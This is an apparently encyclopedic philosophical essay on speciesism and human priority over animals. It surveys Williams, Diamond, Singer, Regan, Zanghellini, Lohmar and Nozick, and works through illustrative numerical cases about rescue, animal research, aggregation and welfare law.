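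Someone who believes in rights could. On Regan's view, the aliens may not kill humans or dolphins for the sake of a better universe, so the example is mainly a problem for utilitarians.

The alien case also puts humans in the unusual position of being the weaker group, fighting for their existence, whereas on a farm they are the dominant group. Williams observes that many people approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups and oppose it in dominant ones, though he doesn't try to explain why. Someone who would join the resistance against the aliens could therefore still think that loyalty justifies much less on a farm.

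### Seeing someone as a fellow human

Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, looks at what people understand by a human being. She starts from the fact that people do not eat their dead except in extreme need or special rituals, even when someone has died in an accident and the flesh would be good to eat. A wish to avoid killing or hurting people can't directly explain this, since the person is already dead. The thought of being eaten after death would distress people, but Diamond thinks it distresses them because a person is not something to eat.

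Other practices show the same attitude. People think a funeral is appropriate for a two-day-old baby but not for a puppy, and the baby's mental capacities don't explain the difference. In Dickens's *Hard Times*, Mr Gradgrind calls a child "Girl number twenty". Diamond says he fails to see that a human being is someone to name, not to number. She distinguishes this from cheating the girl of an inheritance, in which she has an interest. Diamond argues that people learn what a human being is partly by naming children, burying the dead and sitting down together to eat animals, rather than by first finding out what humans are like and then working out how to treat them.

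Diamond is a vegetarian, but she thinks that Singer and Regan argue for vegetarianism in the wrong way. Their arguments give no reason not to eat a cow that lightning has killed, so they can't show that a cow is not something to eat. She appeals instead to the sense that an animal is a fellow creature, which people already show when they feed birds in winter or stop a child from pulling a cat's tail. This sense extends human ideas of company, pity and fairness to animals. People who have it often still eat animals, provided that the animals were hunted fairly or raised without ill-treatment. But it doesn't fit with treating an animal as a mere stage in the production of meat.

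McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, rejects the idea that sharing in a human form of life gives humans a higher status than any animal. According to Grau, McMahan admits that individual capacities can't easily justify the different ways people treat human and animal dead, but he asks whether this is a reason to doubt the theory or the practices. The question is fair because a custom can shape how people think and still be wrong. *Fellow Creatures in Diamond's Moral Philosophy* discusses a related charge of quietism, the worry that Diamond's approach leaves existing practices as they are. Diamond concedes that she can't persuade someone who feels no fellowship with animals at all, though she doubts that an abstract principle of equality would either. Her account explains why people find it natural to treat humans differently, but it does less to show that they are right.

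In *Humanism* (2019), the MIT philosopher Kieran Setiya argues that people have a reason to care about human beings that does not apply to other animals, and that humans have rights against other people that animals lack. He holds that people born with severe cognitive disabilities have equal worth. A right normally binds people whether or not they feel loyal to whoever holds it, so his claim about rights is stronger than Williams's and needs more support.

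Carl Cohen, whom Regan criticised, openly defended speciesism. Hopster quotes him as calling it "essential for right conduct", because people who ignore morally relevant differences between species will misunderstand their duties. Cohen's view is closer to an ordinary ranking than the other three, since a Martian could recognise these differences too. Hopster objects that Cohen misread Singer, who accepts that differences between species matter when they affect which interests an animal has.

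Cohen also has to explain why humans who lack the relevant abilities are included. One familiar answer, which McMahan calls the nature-of-the-kind argument, is that all humans have higher mental capacities by nature, even if some happen to lack them. McMahan thinks this argument fails. Being human may explain why a man's inability to speak is a misfortune for him, but it is harder to see why it should give him the status of those who can speak.

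### The comparison with racism

The most common objection to Williams is that a racist could argue in the same way. As Hopster reports, Singer thinks racism and sexism would have a similar defence. A white man could say that white people matter more to him without appealing to a cosmic point of view. Cohen answers that species differ in morally relevant ways and races do not. Williams can't easily use this answer because he does not base human priority on such differences.

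Williams points out that few racists have thought "he's black" a sufficient reason for discriminating. When they had to justify themselves, they made claims about intelligence or character, which were false and served to keep them in power. People who favour humans usually offer no further reason. Savulescu replies that this difference is accidental, since a racist could appeal to race alone and a defender of human priority could offer bad reasons, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers, correctly, that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked in practice. Williams himself says the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans is not a prejudice. But a racist who stopped lying about intelligence and appealed only to loyalty would still be wrong.

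Williams also notes that oppressed people can speak for themselves, while animals can neither ask for a justification nor understand one. He concludes that the only moral question about animals is how humans should treat them, whereas a white man who thinks this is the only question about black people is already prejudiced. This is a real difference in who can take part in moral argument, but it doesn't determine whose pain matters. A baby's pain matters even though the baby can't ask for a justification either.

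Diamond gives a better reply to the comparison with racism. She argues that people who mistreat slaves or enemies still recognise them as human. A practical-minded slaveholder might think his neighbour foolish for freeing his slaves on his deathbed, but he would think him mad for freeing his cows. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell found that he couldn't shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because he now saw him as a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist". On this account, racists go against an understanding of humanity they already have, while people who favour humans over animals do not. But Diamond thinks people are also inconsistent about animals, since they read their children stories about pigs and then serve them ham. She doesn't consider the comparison with racism entirely mistaken.

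Savulescu also objects that species is an arbitrary category because it depends on such things as chromosomes and the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half of all people are silicon-based. Most people wouldn't mind much, so he concludes that species is not what they care about. Grau replies that Williams has in mind the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics and would cover both groups. This answers the point about chromosomes but not the comparison with racism, because people also had everyday ideas of race long before genetics.

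The force of the comparison with racial loyalty depends largely on why racial loyalty is wrong. If it is wrong because it denies people consideration to which they have an equal claim, then favouring humans is wrong for the same reason only if animals have an equal claim too, which the two sides dispute. The comparison does show, however, that feeling loyal to a group isn't enough to justify favouring its members.

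### Family, nation and species

Some kinds of loyalty seem acceptable. A mother may save her own child before a stranger's because she has brought the child up and is responsible for it. A government may spend more on schools at home than abroad, since its citizens share institutions that they pay for together. But humans in general have no such ties to one another, and Horta noted that many people are closer to some animal than to most humans.

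In *The Value of Relationships*, Herring argues that moral value, in both animals and humans, comes from caring for one another, not from species membership or intelligence. His account fits the mother better than the firefighter, who has never met the tenant. It also seems to offer little to a person without caring relationships, since Herring thinks that human lives have no great value in isolation.

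Zanghellini (2025), in *Affirming animal rights, anthropocentrically*, denies that favouring humans is like nationalism on a larger scale. Nations and tribes create their own conflicts, but some conflicts between species are part of how nature works. Even farmers who grow only vegetables kill countless small animals. If starving rats were about to eat the food a village needed to survive, he thinks the villagers would hardly ask whether the rats' survival mattered as much as their own.

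People who favour fellow humans need not believe that humans are superior. Zanghellini imagines a race of vampires who are more rational and more sentient than humans but need human victims to survive. People would fight back without asking which species was better. This shows that victims need not give way to superior beings, but self-defence explains their resistance as well as loyalty to their species does. A pig would have a similar complaint against most people who eat pork, who usually need the meat far less than the vampires need their victims.

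Another objection is that partiality may permit people to help their own first without permitting them to harm others. A mother may rescue her own child before her neighbour's, but she may not kill her neighbour's child to get a heart that would save her own. By the same reasoning, the firefighter may rescue the tenant before the dog, but it doesn't follow that anyone may farm pigs or experiment on mice.

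The amount of partiality matters too. According to Grau, McMahan grants that special relations may justify a little partiality towards humans. The farmed pig loses 30 points of well-being so that people can gain 3. If people may count human interests double, their gain counts as 6, and farming the pig is still wrong. To justify farming it, they would have to count human interests more than ten times over. A preference that strong would affect the pig much as a very low moral status would.

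Most defenders of this kind of partiality can accept these limits. Williams says that opponents of speciesism often have a point about particular policies, and Grau finds the moral arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing". Zanghellini gives humans priority mainly when vital interests conflict. His example of the rats is still difficult, because keeping them from the food may mean killing them. A mother may not kill her neighbour's starving child to keep food for her own, so partiality alone would not justify killing the rats if they had the same rights as children.

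### Where the preference comes from

Other critics attack the preference for humans through its causes. According to Hopster, the philosopher François Jaquet argued in 2021 that speciesist attitudes result from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. An argument of this kind, which philosophers call a debunking argument, might run as follows:

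1. Many people care about animals but also eat them, which makes them uncomfortable.
2. They reduce the discomfort by coming to believe that animals matter less than humans.
3. They would come to believe this whether or not it was true.
4. So the fact that they believe it is no evidence that it is true.

Zanghellini thinks that evolution makes a widespread preference for one's own species seem inevitable. A critic could take this evolutionary origin as a reason to distrust the preference, because natural selection may have favoured people who put their own kind first whether or not their own kind deserved it.

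Both versions depend on evidence about why people favour humans, which experiments showing only that they do cannot settle. Dissonance about meat is also an unlikely explanation of Diamond's view, since she is a vegetarian. Williams can also reply that he doesn't claim that humans matter more from a neutral standpoint, so he need not treat the preference as evidence that they do. An attachment need not lose its force because it has a cause. For example, evolution probably helps to explain why parents love their children, but few people would conclude that parents should therefore stop loving them.

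A belief is more suspect when its cause is self-serving, as Ouyang argued about the intuitions behind Kagan's view. If Jaquet is right, people who eat meat have reason to distrust their belief that animals matter so little that it is acceptable to eat them. His argument is weaker against the belief that the firefighter should save the tenant, because few people need that belief to excuse anything they do.

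### Partiality without unequal status

According to some recent proposals, humans and animals have equal moral status, but people may favour humans for other reasons. One proposed reason is that what people owe to another being depends on their relationship to it as well as on its status. A pet dog and a wild coyote may have similar minds, but the dog's owner has to feed only the dog. Hopster describes a similar argument by the philosopher Clare Palmer, who thinks that humans must care for domesticated animals because domestication has made them dependent, but need not help wild ones. Family and community ties could likewise give people special duties to other humans, though they would also give people special duties to some animals.

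Another proposal separates what is wrong from what a state may forbid. Many people think adultery is wrong, but few think the police should prevent it. If most citizens support medical research on animals, a government may lack the authority to ban it, even if mice and patients have equal status. The government does have the authority to protect every human research subject, because the same citizens want the law to do so. This could explain why a state may allow the experiments, but not why a scientist may perform them. The proposal also makes protection depend partly on public support, which some humans have lacked in the past.

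A third proposal relies on uncertainty. People understand other humans better than they understand animals, because human minds are more like their own. In a lifeboat, they can be fairly sure that a stranger has plans and wants to live, but they know less about what a dog would lose. They may therefore be justified in saving the stranger, even if the dog turns out to have just as much at stake. This is a reasonable rule for emergencies but a poor reason to ignore animals' pain, since not knowing how much a hen suffers is no evidence that she suffers little. Proponents accept that these proposals support favouring humans only in some situations.

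### Affirming animal rights as humans

Many supporters of animal rights want to abandon anthropocentrism altogether. Zanghellini thinks this is impossible and distinguishes two meanings of the word. Epistemic anthropocentrism is the truism that humans can understand the world only with human minds. For example, he relies on his own observations, his empathy and what he has read about dogs to care for his dog, and he partly projects his own needs onto the animal. Normative anthropocentrism is the view that human interests have a special place in ethics. It doesn't imply that animals matter only for their usefulness, or that people may sacrifice them for any human benefit.

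Zanghellini therefore believes that animals have moral rights. He contrasts them with works of art, which people may also have a duty not to destroy but which have no interests of their own. If living with dogs makes an owner's life better only when she treats them well, it must be because good treatment is good for the dogs. Their well-being therefore matters in its own right, which he takes to be enough for moral rights. But he thinks that people can affirm these rights only from a human standpoint. They use humans as their model of a being with rights, and the duties always fall on humans, so a butterfly's right to life would place no duty on a spider.

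He is right that only humans can have such duties, but this doesn't show that human interests should come first. A doctor has duties, but they are mostly about what is good for her patients. The point about knowledge doesn't show it either. A woman learns everything through her own mind, but it doesn't follow that she should put herself before everyone else.

Zanghellini also argues against Korsgaard that if importance is always importance to someone, then human good must rank higher for humans. But people can care more about another's good than about their own, as parents often do, so it does not follow from Korsgaard's idea that they must rank human good first. Zanghellini himself says that explaining why a preference is inevitable does not justify it. He doubts that anyone can justify the preference for human good, any more than they can justify the desire to live.

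## Whether humans may still come first

Someone who gives up the human-animal hierarchy may still want to put humans first when interests conflict. This can mean several things:

- saving a human before an animal when nobody can save both
- harming an animal to benefit a human
- spending shared resources, such as public money, on humans first

Most people put humans first when they choose whom to save, whom to harm and where to donate. *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?*, by Kahane and Caviola, describes surveys in which 61% of adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs, and about 84% thought it right to kill 10 pigs to save 100 humans. People who divided $100 between two equally effective charities gave an average of $68 to the one that helped humans. A moral hierarchy that ranks humans above animals offers a single justification for all these choices, and without it each choice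 needs a separate one.

### From rescuing to harming

Partiality may permit rescuing one individual before another without permitting harm to the other, and the same is true of priority based on what each has to lose. Many people think a firefighter may save a woman of 25 before a man of 90, but they don't conclude that surgeons may kill the man to give her his kidneys. Concluding that surgeons may kill a dog to save her requires another premise, such as that dogs have no right against being used.

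Abolitionist Approach's *Excerpt from Introduction to Animal Rights*, by Gary Francione, makes a similar point about research. Experiments on unwilling humans would give better data about human illness than experiments on animals do, but most people rule them out from the start, even though they don't care more about the possible subjects than about the patients who would benefit. Caring most about one group therefore does not settle whether people may use another for its benefit.

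A bioethics textbook chapter, *Animal Ethics and Animal Experimentation*, objects to moving straight from throwing the dog out of the lifeboat to eating meat and experimenting on animals, because the lifeboat is an exceptional situation that will probably never happen. This objection is weak, since an unusual case can still reveal a sound principle. Regan's objection that researchers create the danger is stronger, and it also applies to slaughtermen. Another stronger objection is that people who eat pork have far less at stake than the pig.

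A utilitarian such as Singer doesn't treat the difference between harming and failing to help as morally basic. He can still compare what each side stands to lose, so saving the tenant doesn't commit him to farming pigs. But when a painful experiment on animals saves human lives, the humans also have their lives to lose, and he and the defenders of animal rights disagree about such cases.

Some defenders of animal rights, such as the website How Do I Go Vegan, hold that people may prefer the human in a true emergency, provided they didn't create the conflict by denying animals equal consideration. A laboratory that breeds mice to infect them could hardly claim to face an emergency in which either mice or patients must die.

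Priority in rescue doesn't imply priority in spending either. In a fire, the choice is usually between one life and another, but the same amount of money can do much more good in one use than in another. Suppose that $4,000 could either save one person, who would otherwise lose 40 units of well-being, or give 4,000 hens more space, which would benefit each by 0.05 units, for a total of 200. Someone who would always save a person before a hen could still have reason to spend the money on the hens.

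Few people would accept a strict rule of spending on humans first. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, points out that donors can nearly always use their money to save human lives. If human lives always came first, donors should never give anything to animals, however much good it would do. They arguably shouldn't even spend a minute helping a bee out of a room, because those minutes add up to time they could spend helping humans. The same reasoning would count against spending money on theatres and parks. A more moderate priority for humans is easier to defend, but its defenders have to say how much more human interests count.

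### One person or many hens

If human priority rests on how much each individual has to lose, enough animals can outweigh one person. Suppose, for illustration, that a person who dies in a fire loses 40 units of future well-being, perhaps 40 good years worth one unit each. A hen that dies loses 0.5 units, perhaps a year and a half at a third of a unit per year. If like interests count equally, a firefighter should save the person rather than 50 hens. With 80 hens the losses are equal, and with 81 she should save the hens.

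If a hen has a status of 0.1 and a person has a status of 1, each hen's loss counts as 0.05, so it takes the losses of 800 hens to equal one person's. The table compares this with two ways of favouring the person without ranking her above the hens. One counts human interests double out of partiality. The other uses McMahan's account of interests, with an assumed connection to the future of 0.8 for the person and 0.1 for a hen.

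| What the firefighter assumes | Person's loss | Each hen's loss | Hens that balance one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like interests count equally | 40 | 0.5 | 80 |
| Human interests count double | 80 | 0.5 | 160 |
| Weak connections to the future reduce the loss | 32 | 0.05 | 640 |
| A hen has a status of 0.1 | 40 | 0.05 | 800 |

In every row, a large enough number of hens outweighs the person. Giving hens a lower status raises that number tenfold but doesn't remove the limit, so the hierarchy alone can't justify putting one human first no matter how many hens are at stake. McMahan's account gives nearly the same number without any difference in status.

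Uncertainty about what hens feel may matter more than either. The figure of a third of a unit comes from the middle of Rethink Priorities' range of estimates for chickens. If a good year for a hen is worth only what the bottom of that range suggests, more than 13,000 hens balance one person under equal weight. At the top of the range, about 31 do.

### Whether small losses add up

Many people would refuse to let the person die for 81 hens, or even for 801. One possible reason is that small losses to many individuals can't always outweigh a large loss to one. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Saving the Many or the Few* (2022) gives the example of Jones, who is trapped under broadcasting equipment and suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would mean cancelling a commercial that would make billions of World Cup viewers laugh. Many people think the broadcasters must free him, however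 many viewers there are. But most of them would also save five lives rather than one. They seem to believe that numbers count only when the losses are similar enough in size, a view known as limited aggregation.

This view leads to a problem that Eggel and Martin, in *Limited aggregation for resolving human-wildlife conflicts*, illustrate with three choices:

1. Preventing 1,000 broken legs seems better than preventing one case of paralysis.
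2. Preventing a million migraines seems better than preventing 1,000 broken legs.
3. Preventing one case of paralysis seems better than preventing a million migraines.

The preferences are circular. Eggel and Martin adopt a reply by the philosopher David Lefkowitz, who groups harms into overlapping "orbits" and adds them up only within an orbit. Broken legs share one orbit with paralysis and another with migraines, but paralysis and migraines share none. This explains how the circle arises, but not which of the three a doctor should choose when all are available.

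If limited aggregation is right, the next question is whether a hen's death is more like a migraine or a broken leg. The hen's loss of 0.5 units is an eightieth of the person's loss, but it equals half a good year of human life. Many people would think that if a million people each lost half a year, their combined losses could outweigh one death. On these figures, limited aggregation doesn't clearly stop the hens' losses from adding up to outweigh a person's death. At the bottom of the Rethink Priorities range, however, a hen's death would be about as large a loss for the hen as losing one day of life is for a person, and it would be more natural to leave that out.

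Lohmar argues that even losses this small can count. He imagines a species whose members have so much more well-being than humans that saving one does a million times as much good as saving a person. If comparatively tiny benefits never counted, people would have to save one such being rather than a billion humans, although saving the humans would do a thousand times as much good in total. Almost nobody would accept this. People also have little reason to be biased about this case, since no such species is known to exist. They do benefit from believing that small animals can't outweigh humans.

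He therefore proposes that one benefit counts against another if it is large enough either in absolute terms or relative to how well its recipient could ever fare. A bee's life is almost everything the bee can have, so saving many bees could outweigh saving a person. Relieving a mild headache is a small benefit on both measures compared with saving a life, so relieving headaches could not outweigh saving a person, however many were relieved.

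This fits most people's reactions to headaches and Lohmar's imagined species, but it brings back the circle. Lohmar accepts that headaches can outweigh bees' lives because he assumes the two losses are about equal in absolute size. So enough bees outweigh a person, and enough headaches outweigh those bees, yet the person outweighs any number of headaches. Letting all losses add up would avoid the circle, but then enough headaches would outweigh a person's life. Regan's refusal to add up unequal losses also avoids the circle, though it has strange results of its own.

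### A fire, an experiment and a plague of rats

The main positions agree about a fire that threatens one person and one dog, but they disagree when saving humans means harming animals. The last column of the table uses Zanghellini's example of the starving rats, with the assumption that the villagers can protect their food only by killing the rats. Some verdicts are inferences from the general positions, since not all of their defenders discuss every case.

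| Position | Fire: one person or one dog | Painful experiment on animals that would save human lives | Rats eating a village's food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical view | Save the person | Depends on how strong animals' rights are | Kill the rats, unless there are very many |
| Equal consideration with adding up | Save the person | Permissible if the benefits are large enough | Depends on the numbers |
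| Equal inherent value | Save the person | Wrong | Probably kill the rats, however many there are |
| Tethered value | Probably save the person | Wrong | Unclear |
| Partiality towards humans | Save the person | Needs a further argument | Probably kill the rats |

Suppose an experiment would cause 10 units of harm to each of 50 dogs, and the resulting drug would prevent 40 units of harm to each of 1,000 people. The experiment would cause 500 units of harm and prevent 40,000. If only the total matters, it is right. But an experiment that caused 50 units of harm to each of 50 humans would also be right, since it would cause only 2,500 units in total. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Ethics and Animal Research* (2025) raises this worry, and adds that results from human subjects would be more relevant to human medicine. Singer accepts part of the implication. In a passage Korsgaard quotes in *Medical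 Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, he says that a fatal experiment on a brain-damaged human would be right if it were the only way to save several lives.

Most people want to allow the experiment on dogs and forbid the one on humans. Giving humans higher status doesn't justify both judgments on its own, because it makes the dogs count for less without giving the humans a right against being used. Equal status doesn't settle the matter either. Kagan notes that unitarians, who accept equal status, can be utilitarians or can hold that harming the innocent is wrong even when it has better results. So whether humans rank above animals is a separate question from whether harming is worse than failing to help.

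If rights vary in strength, as in Lloyd's formula, the human experiment could be wrong and the dog experiment permissible. If the benefit must be at least 1,000 times the harm when the victims are human, the human experiment would need 2.5 million units of benefit, so it is wrong. If the multiple for dogs is 50, the dog experiment needs 25,000 units and is permissible, but if it is 100, the experiment needs 50,000 and is wrong. Judging the experiments on the hierarchical view therefore requires defending a particular multiple.

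Another proposal is that humans have rights while animals have only interests, which people may weigh against one another. Robert Nozick described this as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", without fully endorsing it. In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, Caviola, Kahane and colleagues found that most people don't quite think this way, though philosophers often assume they do. Participants rated killing 10 healthy individuals to develop a vaccine that would save 100 others of the same species, on a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). The average rating was 2.85 for humans and 4.85 for pigs. A quarter of those asked about pigs, and 65% of those asked about humans, said that killing the 10 would never be right, however many others it saved. Most people seem to give animals some protection against being sacrificed, but much less than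 they give humans.

Korsgaard thinks it is inconsistent to exempt humans from cost-benefit analysis but not animals. If animals are ends in themselves, she argues, people may not sacrifice an animal's good for someone else's, even if pain and death always matter less to animals than to humans. A defender of Nozick's proposal could answer that rights protect autonomy, which most animals lack. That would be consistent, but it would leave infants and some severely impaired humans without the rights other humans have.

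Korsgaard also doubts that anyone can weigh the harms of animal research against its benefits. Scientific knowledge builds up over centuries, so it's unclear whether the harm done to find a cure includes harm to every animal from which earlier scientists learned how bodies work, or to those in experiments from which they learned nothing. But a scientist planning an experiment needs to estimate only the harms and benefits it will add. Even that is often hard. Kitcher (2015), in *Experimental Animals*, calls the discovery of insulin a very special case because it saved millions of lives using a small number of animals. He says that the benefits of most animal experiments do not so clearly outweigh the harms.

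The villagers gain nothing from the rats' bodies, so Korsgaard's objection to using animals doesn't settle their case. Francione compares animals that die when farmers plant vegetables with people who die on new roads, since both kinds of death are foreseeable but unintended. Poisoning rats is harder to excuse this way because it is meant to kill them, so the villagers would have to appeal to something like self-defence.

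If losses are added together, the villagers may not even have the stronger case. If 20 people would starve, losing 800 units in total, and saving them meant killing 10,000 rats that would lose 0.1 units each, the rats would lose 1,000 units in total, so equal weight would favour the rats. Counting human interests double would reverse this, as would giving rats a status of 0.1. A utilitarian could also point out that the rats may starve once the grain runs out, in which case they lose less by being killed now.

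Eggel and Martin discuss a milder conflict, in which young wild hogs play in a field that farmers depend on for food. They think the farmers may scare the hogs away, however many there are, because the hogs can play elsewhere. If the hogs were starving, their interests would be serious enough for their number to matter. Eggel and Martin assume that animals matter less than humans, but they think basic animal interests can outweigh basic human ones when the animals are far more numerous, perhaps by 1,000 to one. They therefore doubt that it is always right to kill huge numbers of wild animals to prevent a disease from spreading to people. Three earlier philosophers they discuss, James Sterba, J. Baird Callicott and Donald VanDeVeer, put basic human needs first regardless of numbers.

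### Whether intuitions about rescue are good evidence

Every position in the table supports the firefighter saving one person before one dog. It is harder to explain why she should save one person before 100 dogs. If the person loses 50 units and each dog loses 5, the dogs lose ten times as much in total. The 61% of adults who would save the person must therefore be giving dogs a very low status, refusing to add up the dogs' losses, strongly favouring their own species, or making a mistake.

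Kahane and Caviola give some reasons to suspect a mistake. In a study of 249 American children aged six to ten, 71% would save 100 dogs rather than one human, and 35% would save even one dog over one human. The children rated the mental capacities of dogs and humans much as adults did, so ignorance of how the two differ doesn't explain their answers. But the study doesn't show whether children or adults are right, because growing up can correct moral errors or introduce them.

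In a different experiment, about harming rather than rescue, adults thought it more wrong to kill 10 permanently unconscious patients to save 100 others like them than to kill 10 puppies to save 100 puppies, although they believed that the puppies could suffer more. This suggests that their judgments don't depend only on how much each victim can suffer. Kahane and Caviola consider species membership morally irrelevant, and conclude that people are partly responding to it. They think it would be premature to dismiss the preference for humans entirely, but they also think the gap in status between humans and animals would be considerably smaller without such biases.

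Williams would deny that being human is irrelevant, so their conclusion won't persuade someone who already accepts his view. But people who explain the preference by what humans have to lose can't easily dismiss these findings, because permanently unconscious patients seem to have less to lose than puppies. Lohmar adds that people find very large numbers hard to grasp, so their reactions to millions of small animals may not reflect how many there are. Intuitions about one person and one dog are therefore better evidence than those about one person and a million hens.

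## What protects animals if they are not ranked below people

Giving up the human-animal hierarchy could deprive animals of the protection they already have. Whether it would depends on which parts of the ordinary view rely on that hierarchy.

### A permission and a limit

Under the humane-use principle, people may use and kill animals but must not make them suffer unnecessarily. Francione, in *The problems of animal welfare and the importance of vegan education*, describes the usual reasoning, which is that animals have less moral value than humans and "therefore" people may use them if they do so humanely. Animals' lower rank is used here to justify using them, but the rule against unnecessary suffering requires only that animals have moral standing. If a pig's pain matters for the pig's own sake, a farmer has a reason not to beat it, whether or not the pig ranks below him. Similarly, laws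 against cruelty to children don't assume that children rank below adults.

People can also defend the permission without the ranking. Francione (2022), in *Animal welfare and society*, attributes one such defence to Bentham, who thought that a cow cares how people treat her but not whether they kill her, because she isn't self-aware. Francione replies with the example of a man with late-stage dementia who lives entirely in the present. Most people would refuse to kill him painlessly for his organs, so they seem to think he has an interest in living. They might have other reasons for sparing him, such as the wishes he once had. But Bentham's claim that the cow has no interest in living is hard to defend. Even McMahan's account, which gives less weight to an animal's interest in its future, rarely gives it none.

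English law puts the limit into practice through the test of unnecessary suffering. Section 4 of the *Animal Welfare Act 2006* tells courts to consider, among other things:

- whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced the suffering
- whether the conduct complied with any relevant law, licence or code of practice
- whether it had a legitimate purpose, such as protecting a person, property or another animal
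- whether the suffering was "proportionate to the purpose of the conduct concerned"
- whether a reasonably competent and humane person would have acted that way.

If a police horse breaks a leg during a riot, a court may well find its suffering necessary because the police were protecting people, but it would not find the suffering necessary if the rider had injured the horse in a fit of temper.

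The ranking can enter this test through the word "proportionate", because a court must decide how much an animal's suffering and a human purpose each matter before it can compare them. The farmed pig loses ten times what the eaters gain, so its suffering is disproportionate unless the court heavily discounts its interests. In practice, courts seldom make this comparison. *Animals as Property* argues that the law generally allows any treatment that an industry's customs can justify. A court might ask whether a farmer needed an electric prod to load his pigs, but not whether anyone needed the pork. Francione thinks most people in rich countries don't need it, so if they took their own principle literally, they would already have to stop eating animals. Someone could answer that "necessary" means proportionate, not unavoidable, but the farmed pig's suffering is hard to call proportionate either.

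Stucki, in *Towards a Theory of Legal Animal Rights*, reaches a similar conclusion about the law. She says that if welfare laws give animals any rights, many of these are oddly narrow, such as a Swiss chick's right not to be stacked on top of other chicks when it is killed. They protect an animal's lesser interests but allow people to override its interest in staying alive. Broader protections, such as the ban on unnecessary suffering, give way to human interests as minor as preferences in food or fashion. But Stucki also argues that modern welfare laws make sense only if they protect animals for their own sake.

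Lawmakers may already accept the one assumption needed to limit how people treat animals. Without ranking people above animals, we would still have a reason to forbid cruelty, and it would be harder to show that harm to an animal was proportionate to the benefit. We would also need another defence for using animals. Keeping the ranking doesn't by itself justify using them, since Kagan ranks people above animals and still condemns most of what people do to them. Welfare law would still have a purpose if farming ended, because people could still neglect their dogs.

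### Stewardship

First Things argued that human exceptionalism gives people special obligations as well as special rights. A common form of this idea is stewardship, the view that humans have been put in charge of other creatures and must look after them. But being in charge of others doesn't mean being worth more than they are. A guardian who manages an orphan's money has duties to him because she controls the money and he can't protect himself, not because she matters more than he does. Humans control what farm animals eat, where they live and when they die, so humans would have a guardian's duties to them even if both had equal status.

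Some religious believers think that stewards answer to God, who owns the world and its animals. This can give them a strong reason to treat animals well, but the duty is owed to God, just as a duty to look after a borrowed horse may be owed to its owner. If the horse also counts for its own sake, the borrower has a reason not to starve it even when the owner doesn't care.

Kant's view of animals has the same gap. He taught that cruelty to animals hardens people towards one another. In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick doubts this. He says that if animals didn't matter, a person who understood the difference between animals and people should be able to kill animals without becoming a danger to anyone. He asks whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around. *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn* replies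 that this objection applies only to Kant's lectures. Kant's mature writings forbid torturing an animal even when no other person would be affected, but they don't explain why humans may cage and kill animals as mere means.

Nozick gives a simpler case. Suppose that snapping your fingers to music would, by a strange causal chain, kill 10,000 contented cows that nobody owns. Snapping your fingers then seems wrong, and the obvious explanation is what would happen to the cows. We can give that explanation without mentioning the rank of the person snapping.

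### Killing as predators do

Another objection is that equality with animals would free people from their duties. Lions do nothing wrong when they kill zebras. If humans are just one animal among others, the objection goes, they do nothing wrong when they kill pigs.

A lion that kills a zebra is innocent because, unlike a person, it can't consider reasons for and against killing, not because the zebra's death is unimportant. When a toddler pulls a cat's tail, nobody blames her, but her father ought to stop her and ought not to do it himself. He has a duty that she lacks, yet no one concludes that he has a higher moral status. Duties come from being able to act on reasons, and having more duties doesn't make someone worth more.

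The comparison with predators would also justify too much. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, and no one thinks this permits men to kill their stepchildren. And lions need meat to survive, while most people who buy pork have other food. However, because a diet of natural plant foods may lack some nutrients, Zanghellini thinks any duty to be vegan may depend on whether people can get and afford supplements or enriched food.

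Some people argue that animals can't have rights because they can't have duties. Stucki replies that a right always implies a duty for someone, but not necessarily for the one who has the right. For example, a baby's right to food places a duty on its parents, not on the baby. In the same way, a hen could have a right that places duties only on humans.

If people must act on reasons, though, they may seem to have a duty to stop the lions. Woollard (2021), in *Utilitarianism for animals*, discusses this problem, which she takes from Alison Hills. Wild animals are constantly starving, falling ill or being eaten, and a utilitarian who counts their pain would have to spend her life helping them. She might say that zebra pain counts for less than her career, so she may keep working while lions eat hundreds of zebras alive. But utilitarians see no basic difference between causing harm and allowing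 it, so ranking zebras lower would also permit her to inflict the same pain on hundreds of them if her career required it.

Woollard's own solution doesn't depend on how zebras rank. She argues that people's bodies and possessions wouldn't really belong to them if they always had to use them for others' needs. This limits people's duty to rescue zebras but doesn't similarly excuse hurting them, since leaving zebras alone doesn't put anyone's body or possessions at their service. A committed utilitarian will reject the distinction between doing and allowing harm. For those who accept it, the distinction explains why people may let lions kill zebras but still have strong reasons not to kill zebras themselves.

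### Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people

Nozick's "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" combines two rules. People may harm animals only if the total benefit to humans and animals is greater than the loss. They may never use or sacrifice a human being for the benefit of animals, and may do so for the benefit of other people either not at all or only under much stricter conditions. The verdicts below follow from these rules and use the same invented numbers as before for the pig and the dogs.

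| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Killing one zebra to save two | Permitted |
| Causing 50 dogs 500 units of harm to prevent 40,000 units of harm to people | Permitted |
| Farming a pig that loses 30 units so that people gain 3 | Forbidden |
| Causing one person slight discomfort to spare 10,000 animals terrible suffering | Forbidden |

Milburn (2017), in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals*, reports that the political theorist Robert Garner treats the slogan as a short statement of the animal welfare ethic. Yet the slogan's rule for animals is much stricter than welfare law as courts apply it, because it gives an animal's suffering full weight. On the mixed view, humans rank higher because they have rights that animals lack, not because the same amount of pain counts for more in a human.

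Nozick himself concluded that Americans should not eat animals, because the extra pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify killing them. He imagines a man who enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but the only place he can swing it is where he would hit a cow's head. The man doesn't want to hurt the cow, but another exercise, such as touching his toes, would be less fun. Nozick asks what principle would forbid the man to swing the bat but let him kill a cow because he likes the taste. He admits that someone who can't find such a principle might decide that swinging the bat is acceptable.

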